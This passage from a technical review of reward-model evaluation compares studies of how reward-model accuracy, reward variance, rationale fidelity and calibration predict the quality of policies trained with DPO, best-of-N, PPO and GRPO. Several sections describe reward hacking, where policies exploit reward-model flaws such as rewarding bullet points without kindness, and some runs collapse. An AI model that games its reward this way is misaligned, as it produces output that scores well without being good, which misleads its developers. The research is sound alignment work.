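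### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In their DPO experiment, Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of a synthetic gold reward. All nine reward models scored the same answers. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the rejected answer came from a randomly chosen rank that was the same for all nine models. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users voted on the trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without knowing which was which. Each pairing received about 190 votes.

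The best policy came from Athene-RM-70B. Its gain of 38 points corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the original Llama model.

Accuracy on human votes predicted these ratings better than any other measure in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final ratings. The scores they list give a correlation of about 0.71 for accuracy over all the votes and about 0.60 for mean accuracy on checked answers. Mathematics was the most predictive of the five checked tests. Among these models, higher RewardBench scores went with lower ratings.

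How well a reward model ranked whole language models barely predicted how good a policy it would produce. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's choices produced a ranking of 20 language models that had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from human votes, the highest of the nine reward models. But it also had the lowest accuracy on single pairs, 56.6%, and its policy rated 5 points below the original Llama model. DPO requires a reward model to choose between two answers from the same language model, which is a different skill from ranking language models.

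Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted its policy's rating better than its average did. They put the scores for hard prompts, easy prompts, coding, mathematics and other categories on a common scale, then tried different ways of combining them. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 when they used a value near the bottom of each model's range. They explain this by arguing that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak. But the policy in this experiment had little chance to search for such areas, because DPO trained it on a fixed set of answers. A simpler reason may be that a reward model with 50% accuracy on code labels code at random, and good labels for poetry can't make up for that.

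Individual results fit the simple model less well than the correlation suggests. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B matched 62.4% of the votes but its policy gained nothing, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B matched 59.1% and its policy gained 22 points. Always choosing the longer answer would match 59.8% of the votes, more than three of the nine reward models did. Accuracy on these votes therefore partly measures how well a reward model matches the voters' preference for longer answers. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final ratings for style, accuracy on votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checked answers predicted them as well as before.

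The correlation also depends heavily on two reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which had the highest accuracy on votes and produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.71 to about 0.28 over the remaining seven. Four of the nine people who wrote the benchmark paper had also worked on Athene. The voters didn't know which model they were judging, so this doesn't make the votes less reliable, but replicating the result with other reward models would be reassuring.

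### Best-of-N and PPO disagree about the same reward models

The largest positive result comes from *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model from Ai2, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. They then used each of 113 reward models to choose one answer per prompt. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

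Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with results on the seven tests. Math predicted results in mathematics and programming well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the tests requires what they measure.

Using Tulu helped produce a clear result. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger language models, but too many of their 16 answers were correct, so it made little difference which answer a reward model chose. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy whose answers vary considerably in quality.

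The results with PPO were very different. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table groups the reward models by their starting point and training data. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
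|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, data matched to the policy's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but very weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on the Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, a gap of 19 points on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy at 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy at 59.8. Lower scores meant worse policies below about 50, but above that PPO seemed to reach a limit close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model, which may make the limit look firmer than it is. If a poor reward model improves the policy at first and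 makes it worse later, the best checkpoint comes from before the decline.

The three reward models in the last row were the best of the 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-16, yet their policies improved little. The highest-scoring of them, at 72.9, raised its policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Different training data can't explain all of this. One of the three was trained on the same Tulu preference data as several reward models in the first row, with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. Its policy reached 56.4, while theirs reached 59.5 and 60.3. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

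Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. They advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the leading model. They don't establish why lineage matters, but their finding that reward models slightly favour the writing of the model they were built on may explain this. Under best-of-16, all the candidates come from Tulu, so this preference has little effect on which one is selected. PPO can change the policy's writing, so much of the training with a Llama-based reward model might go towards making Tulu sound like Llama. The evidence covers a single policy, and nobody has reported the reverse experiment, in which Tulu-based reward models train a Llama policy.

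Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark's correlation with PPO results is 0.72, but it becomes −0.72 when the three very weak models are excluded. For the remaining 14, the correlation with best-of-16 results is about 0.66. The same benchmark can therefore help in choosing a reward model to select answers but mislead in choosing one to train a policy.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

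Generative reward models write out their reasons, so researchers can check how they reached a verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models with similar accuracy. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B chose the right answer in 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. They then used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, code, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

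Lai and colleagues trace the difference to what they call spurious correctness. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and gives practical advice in a bulleted list, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A reward model that scores the first answer higher because of its bullet points ranks the pair correctly, but for a bad reason. This doesn't lower its accuracy on a fixed test set as long as the better answers also tend to have bullet points. During training, however, the policy can add bullet points without adding kindness, and the reward model will still reward it.

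To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's reasons covered the explanation's main points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that failed the check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the reasons pass the check.

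They also trained their own reward models. They rewarded some for correct verdicts alone and others only when the reasons matched as well, a method called R-Align. Every policy in the table started as Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 over eight tests.

| Reward model | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity score, HelpSteer3 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
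| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | collapsed |

According to Lai and colleagues, the fidelity score has a correlation of 0.95 with the policy's average on HelpSteer3, and accuracy only 0.37. The contrast is similar on the other two benchmarks, but it comes mostly from one reward model, RRM-32B. Over the other six, the correlation is about 0.90 for the fidelity score and about 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy therefore failed badly for one reward model out of seven, which is serious for a developer who chooses that model but doesn't show that accuracy is generally a weak guide.

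The comparison of training methods is stronger evidence for checking reasons. At 8 billion parameters, R-Align and training on verdicts led to nearly the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, yet the R-Align policy scored 2.1 points higher. About half of the improvement came from two tests of general conversation, and the other half came from tests of mathematics and code. The policy did worse on tests of instruction following and multi-turn dialogue. One result also goes against the theory. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts lowered its fidelity score from 44.5 to 40.1 but led to a slightly better policy than the untrained model did.

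There are two other reasons for caution about the experiment. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may partly explain the result of the opening comparison with RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the reference explanations and did the checking for the fidelity score, so a reward model might lose points for giving a sound reason that Gemini had not given.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoid the first of these dependencies by using human explanations from HelpSteer3, which GPT-5 split into separate points such as "exceeds the character limit". The model under test lists five reasons for its verdict, and another language model matches them to the human points. Each reason can match only one point, so a model can't score well with a single vague reason. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points matched by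 the model's reasons.

Among 19 language models, the best found only about 40% of the points that humans made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one case, where the user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, both models preferred the answer that kept to the limit. o3 had checked the lengths, while o3-mini gave the answer credit for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters". The measure seems fairly stable. Replacing the language model that does the matching hardly changed the scores, and a second set of examples, from creative writing and with different annotators, ranked the models in a similar order.

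Wang and colleagues also found that training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. It lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding correct verdicts in proportion to the quality of the reasons raised consistency to 0.37.

They then trained a policy with each kind of reward model and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1 with the reward model trained on reasons and 62.0 with the one trained on verdicts. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping error bars. The reward model trained on reasons was also more accurate, scoring 87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench and 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult reasoning, so its accuracy could explain the better policy as easily as its reasoning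 could.

Neither method applies directly to scalar reward models, which output scores without reasons. A developer can look for similar faults in them by changing the style of an answer while keeping its content, as RM-Bench does.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the optimizer. Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the policy already writes, and these are often similar to the answers in a test set. PPO keeps producing new answers and reinforces whatever scores well, so it can reach errors that no test pair contains. DPO on a fixed set of answers lies between the two, because the reward model affects what the policy learns but never scores the answers that the policy writes afterwards. Accordingly, best-of-N has the most consistent correlations, at 0.75 in Wen and colleagues' experiments and 0.87 in Malik and colleagues'.

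The correlation between accuracy and policy performance also depends on the range of reward models compared. When their accuracies are similar, other influences account for more of the variation between policies, so the correlation shrinks. If a wide range of reward models gives a correlation of 0.87, a group whose accuracy varies three tenths as much would give about 0.47, assuming all other influences stay the same. Malik and colleagues deliberately included very poor reward models in their PPO runs, while Frick and colleagues chose nine that were popular and had good RewardBench scores. Most developers also choose among the leading models, and would never consider one trained on reversed labels.

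Several of the samples are also too small for firm conclusions. The intervals below treat the reward models as independent draws from a larger population, but many of them share a developer or a base model, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

| Result | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, benchmark score and best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
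| Frick and colleagues, accuracy on votes and rating after DPO | 9 | 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.93 |
| Lai and colleagues, correct verdicts and policy's average | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity score and policy's average | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 means that accuracy could be an excellent predictor of policy quality or a nearly worthless one. Samples this small give almost no support to claims that one measure predicts slightly better than another, such as 0.80 for the weakest categories against 0.77.

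Finally, the studies use different standards for a good policy. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and the policy against the same gold model, which is the most favorable test of whether accuracy predicts policy quality. Frick and colleagues used nearly the same standard for both, because the votes in the benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model whose scores matched Arena voters' preferences could do well at every stage. Malik and colleagues mostly used tests with checkable answers, where a pleasing style doesn't raise the score.

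A developer can remove most of these differences by running a small version of the experiment in the intended setting. The developer would build three or four reward models on the policy's own base model, choose them to differ clearly in accuracy, and train a policy against each with the planned optimizer and prompts. If the policies are equally good, as nine policies were in Malik and colleagues' experiment, further gains in accuracy are probably not worth pursuing. If the most accurate reward model produces the worst policy, the first things to check are its lineage and the styles it scores highly.

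## Whether the size of reward differences matters in training

Suppose one reward model scores three answers to a prompt 0, 0.1 and 1, and another scores the same answers 0, 0.9 and 1. The order is the same, so both models have the same accuracy, and best-of-N picks the same answer with either. GRPO subtracts the mean score of the group and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the answers these weights:

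| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.82 | −0.59 | +1.41 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 | −1.41 | +0.59 | +0.82 |

Training makes the middle answer less likely in the first row and more likely in the second. This reversal comes from comparing each score with an average. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cause it, since RLOO, which skips that step, still gives the middle answer −0.4 and +0.4. The order of the scores is enough to determine whether training makes the best and worst answers more or less likely, but for every answer in between, the direction depends on the spacing of the scores. In this example, the middle answer's weight changes sign at a score of 0.5, so a small error near that point can reverse the direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from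 Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how far a reward model's parameters would have to move before an answer's weight changed sign.

The spacing between rewards may matter less in the long run. Without a KL penalty, the best possible policy always gives the top-scoring answer, whatever the other scores are. But with a penalty of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of the middle answer over the worst by about 2.7 if the middle answer scores 0.1 higher, and by about 8,100 if it scores 0.9 higher. Developers also usually stop long before a policy reaches its optimum, so the speed and route of training matter too.

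### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues use reward variance to connect the spacing of a reward model's scores to the speed of training. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over one policy's answers to one prompt, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

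A simple policy shows why low variance slows training. Give each answer its own adjustable weight, and let the probabilities follow from the weights by the softmax function. If π(y) is the probability of an answer, training in very small steps without a KL penalty raises the average gold reward at the rate

Σ π(y)² × A(y) × A_gold(y)

where A(y) is the answer's score minus the policy's average score, and A_gold(y) is the same difference in gold reward. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often, with gold rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. A reward model that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 raises the gold reward at a rate of 0.08. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 is just as accurate but raises it at a rate of 0.002, which is 40 times slower. The objective is nearly flat, because shifting probability from one answer to the other hardly changes the average score.

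This describes only the start of training, and the gradient might grow quickly afterwards. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient stays small for some time. Their theorem covers ordinary language models and any reward function used to judge them, including the gold reward. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

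constant × V^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the amount of improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. The cube root makes the guarantee fairly mild, since a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum time only tenfold. *MMR1* (2025) instead gives a lower bound on the expected improvement in the training reward for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. This bound grows in proportion to the variance, so prompts with widely spread scores guarantee some progress.

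Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model's accuracy does not determine its reward variance or how quickly it improves a policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given improvement in gold reward takes arbitrarily long, because its scores for all likely answers are almost equal. Another reward model orders almost every pair wrongly but produces the improvement quickly, because it scores one good answer far above the rest. It ranks the other answers so badly that, with 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. Both are extreme constructions for a policy with a separate weight for each answer, and the theorem does not show that developers are likely to train such reward models.

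Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing variances makes sense only after putting the reward models on a common scale. Scaling up the scores does little to fix low variance, because in practice the gradient is estimated from a small sample of answers, and scaling magnifies the noise in that estimate along with the signal. Razin and colleagues tried scaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as without it.

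### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward and relabelled the preference dataset UltraFeedback with it. They trained five reward models on different mixes of answer pairs. The share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, ranged from 0% to 100%, and the pairs for the remaining prompts came from the other language models in UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences between the gold scores without changing their order. They then trained the policy with RLOO for six epochs, in three separate runs for each reward model.

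The last column below ranks the reward models by the gain in gold reward after one epoch. This ranking follows from the paper's rank correlations, which fit only one order of the six.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Place by gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
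| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The perfectly accurate reward model produced a smaller gain than four models that misordered about a third of the policy's answer pairs. Even with the unsqueezed gold reward, which had a variance of 0.256, training was slower at first than with some of the learned reward models.

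Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The 95% intervals are wide because there were only six reward models: about 0.07 to 0.98 for variance and 0.54 to 0.99 for the average.

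Much of the argument also depends on the squeezed reward model. Among the five reward models learned from preferences, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from them which of the two helped. Only the squeezed model separates the two, and no developer would build it. Its result shows that low variance can cancel the benefit of perfect accuracy, but not how often ordinary reward models have that problem. The ranking also suggests that variance isn't a complete explanation, because the reward model in last place had almost three times the variance of the one above it.

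The advantage of high variance is limited to early training. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes declined, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less drift from the starting policy. Razin and colleagues therefore don't recommend choosing a reward model by variance alone.

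### Why the best reward model differs by policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose one reward model gives high scores only to good answers in verse, and another only to good answers in prose. If a policy never writes verse, the first model gives all its answers the same score and training doesn't improve it, while the second model works well. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this, again for policies with a separate weight for each answer. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

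Experiments tested this with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied by policy and was not always the most accurate. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but gold reward did not rise to match, because too many of its large reward differences favored the worse response.

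Shang and colleagues' data contain an even sharper case. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and also used ArmoRM as the gold reward. One of the 13, internlm2-1_8b-reward, agreed with the gold reward on 82.8% of preference pairs, about average for the group. OLMo-2-1B-SFT gained more gold reward from it than from any other reward model. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct collapsed when trained with it, and GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's in only 0.9% of cases.

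### Small differences, noise and ranks

GRPO seems to avoid the problem of low variance, since dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt's scores the same spread. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 get weights of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same weights as scores of −1, 0, 0 and 1. This helps if the small differences reflect quality, but if they are noise, the policy is trained on them as strongly as on real differences in quality.

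*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a score as true quality plus random error and argues that the division is harmful when the errors are large compared with the real differences in quality. In its experiments with a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving out the division improved the policy's win rates and the variety of its answers. Leaving it out made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the squared error in a prompt's update. If the noise and everything else stay the same, this bound is ten times as high when the reward variance is a tenth as large.

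Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this gives the same weights as RLOO up to a constant factor, which the learning rate can absorb.

Whether calibration can help depends on the choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Suppose a calibrated judge gives two answers to one prompt 95% and 5%, and two answers to another prompt 55% and 45%. Dr. GRPO assigns weights of ±0.45 to the first pair and ±0.05 to the second, so the policy learns mostly from the more confident judgement. GRPO assigns ±1 to both pairs, so the difference in confidence is lost.

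*GOPO* (2026) goes further and discards the size of the differences. It replaces the scores of the answers to each prompt with their ranks, on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons, which makes the order of their scores the most reliable part of their output. With evenly spaced ranks, the middle answer in the opening example would get a weight of zero in both cases. Policies trained this way improved faster than those trained with GRPO across several tasks, model sizes and reward models, and they won more comparisons judged by AI models.

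This is the best evidence that training can do without the size of reward differences, but it is confounded by update size. According to *GOPO*'s analysis, ranks usually produce larger updates than GRPO's weights, especially when each prompt has few answers, and the policy moves away from its starting point faster. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger steps, which a higher learning rate would also provide.

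*RRC* (2026) takes the opposite view. It proves that GRPO's update is the same as it would be with the true qualities if the scores for each prompt equal those qualities multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The Pearson Distance Correlation also rewards score gaps that are proportional to the true ones. Reward models don't meet *RRC*'s condition exactly, so its proof is compatible with the results of *GOPO*. Accurate gaps help, but gaps that are mostly noise may be less useful than ranks alone. Nobody has yet measured how accurate gaps must be to work better than ranks.

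### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance describes the scores of all the answers together. Shang and colleagues ask what a wrong score for a single answer does to training, and they sort errors by their effect on the gold reward:

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | The policy learns to give the bad answer |
| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | Harmful | Training can stall near that answer |
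| The wrong score is still below the policy's average | Usually benign | Training pushes the answer down anyway |
| The policy almost never gives the answer | Benign for a limited time | The push is proportional to the answer's probability |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy can't stall near that answer |

In one of their simulations of the stall, the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad answers with rewards of −1 share the rest. The average reward is 0, so the initial push (probability times advantage) is 0.4 towards the mediocre answer and 0.05 towards the best one. The mediocre answer takes probability from all the others, including the best. As its probability approaches 100%, the average reward approaches 0.8, the rewards of the policy's answers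 hardly vary, and training nearly stops.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The push on the best answer rises to 0.095 and the push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.05, so the policy moves straight to the best answer.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay from the stall can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The relative delay in the proof grows slowly, however. Ignoring constants, if p is the starting probability of the best answer, escaping the stall takes at least p^(−14/13) units of time, and the direct route takes at most p^(−1). At p = 0.001, the ratio is only 1.7. The real delay may be longer, since the proof gives a minimum. The delay also depends on how the network represents the answers. If it represents the best answer and the mediocre one similarly, making one more likely also makes the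 other more likely, and the mediocre answer may do no harm.

The guarantee for rare answers also depends on how long training lasts. For a wrong score to have no effect, the answer's starting probability must be below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training continues. Suppose a policy has a separate weight for each answer, and one answer's score is wrong by 1. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the error is guaranteed to shift the policy by less than one percentage point only if the answer's starting probability was below about one in a million. The policy in the earlier example gave the flattering but false answer once in 1,000 tries, which is too often for the guarantee to cover, so that error does not count as benign.

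The same mechanism affects partial credit. Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two extra instructions that a program could check, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction obeyed, and the other gave one point only for obeying both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, partial credit could leave the policy obeying only the easy one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the other half. When the two instructions were about equally hard, both rewards usually worked.

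### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned part of this theory into a metric. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrongly ordered pair if the rejected answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt. A pair therefore counts as right when

score of the rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.0 and the rejected one 1.4. If the policy's own answers average 2.0, training would make both answers less likely, and the metric counts the pair as right. If they average 1.2, training would make the rejected answer more likely, and the metric counts the pair as wrong. An evaluator can estimate the average from a few samples; Shang and colleagues used ten per prompt.

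They compared the two metrics on their four policies and 13 reward models, with RLOO training on UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the gain in gold reward, recomputed from the values in the paper. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each metric.

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, ordinary accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
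|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama policies. With OLMo, it barely changed the correlation and made the choice of reward model slightly worse. With Qwen, it changed each reward model's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction tuning, so its own answers probably scored very low. Hardly any rejected answers scored even lower, so there were almost no errors for the metric to disregard.

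Even the best correlation, 0.40, has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8 with 13 reward models. Shang and colleagues describe robust evaluation as an open problem. They tried giving more weight to pairs whose answers the policy was more likely to write, but this did not help consistently. One obstacle may be that a label records only which answer is better, so the metric does not distinguish an excellent preferred answer from a mediocre one. A low score for a mediocre answer might have been a beneficial error.

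### Calibration while the policy changes

If the size of reward differences matters, well-calibrated scores should produce a better policy. Wen and colleagues' experiment could not test this properly because it used no KL penalty and measured calibration on a fixed set of answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested.

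The judge is a language model with 26 billion parameters and an added layer that returns probabilities for a list of options. For each answer to a mathematics problem, it estimates the probability that the final result is correct, without seeing the solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor averaged its estimates over both orders of the options and fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models. They then froze the judge and used its probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B with the Dr. GRPO loss, which preserves the size of reward differences.

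Each run had 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of 25,600 answers. A program checked every answer against the solution, so calibration could be tracked as the policy changed. The main comparison was with a standard judge that used the same language model, prompt and calibration procedure. This judge took its probabilities from the model's next-token predictions.

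| Reward | Calibration error on the policy's answers | Brier score | Policy's accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 72.2% |
| Random | | | 72.8% |
| Standard judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Checking against the solution | | | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge had about half the standard judge's calibration error, and its average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. There was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. But the policy trained with it beat the standard judge's by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration improved the policy.

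One reason, according to Agnihotri and Kapoor, is that all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups, which left the policy almost nothing to learn. For right-or-wrong rewards, reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, so it is zero in these groups. *PAPO* (2026) shows that the problem gets worse as the policy improves. During training of Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 or 0, the share of groups without any signal rose from about 40% to 69%.

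Subtracting the group's average also removes some of the benefit of calibration. If a judge scores every answer to a problem 10 points too low, its calibration is poor but the policy gets exactly the same update. A clear separation between right and wrong answers to the same problem does help the policy. The calibrated judge was also better at this, ranking the correct answer first 59.3% of the time when only one of the eight was correct, compared with 52.3% for the standard judge. Even if the policy trained with the calibrated judge had clearly won, the result would not have shown whether calibration or ranking was responsible.

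The judge's calibration did not carry over to a further run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The reward in this run also included partial credit for correct steps. It averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a much smaller gap than the 1 and 0 given by checking answers against the solutions. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from the solutions. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that this difference could be due to chance, since they trained each policy only once.

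### Whether to test on the policy's own answers

Reward variance, harm-aware accuracy and calibration during training all require samples from the policy. Evidence is mixed on whether such samples help when measuring plain accuracy.

Razin and colleagues found that the source of the test answers could reverse the ranking of reward models by accuracy. In their Pythia experiment, the reward model trained entirely on other models' answers had the highest accuracy of the five learned models on UltraFeedback, 76.2%, and the lowest on the policy's own answers, 58.7%. It also produced the smallest gain in gold reward. They report that reward models with this pattern of accuracy tend to work badly and to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found that taking test answers from the policy did not consistently improve the prediction of regret, and they suggest that it may be unnecessary.

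Wen and colleagues made their reward models by flipping random labels in a single dataset. A model trained on more flipped labels should be worse on every kind of answer, so almost any test set would put the models in roughly the right order. Razin and colleagues varied which answers the reward models trained on, so each model judged some answers well and others poorly. Their experiment is the better guide for choosing among reward models from different developers, which also have different training data.

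Other results support testing close to the intended use. When Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, its rank correlation with the gain in gold reward fell for all four policies. The RewardBench 2 correlations, recomputed from their values, were 0.18 for Qwen, −0.24 and −0.40 for the Llama policies, and −0.89 for OLMo. They had relabelled the benchmark with their gold reward, so the drop must come from the prompts and answers rather than a different standard of quality. However, the answers to the training prompts came from UltraFeedback, not from the policies, so the comparison supports matching the prompts more directly than it supports sampling from the policy.

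RewardBench 2 is not the only benchmark with this weakness. Malik and colleagues report benchmark scores for eight strong reward models that share a lineage with their policy. The one that scored lowest on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench produced the best policy after PPO, by a small margin.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) varied the source of the training answers. It trained one reward model on pairs from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 labelling both sets. The resulting policies had win rates of 26.8% with the policy's pairs and 22.4% with Gemini's. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, was no higher than with the policy's pairs alone. Since GPT-4.1 also judged the win rates, the extra gain may reflect GPT-4.1's particular preferences.

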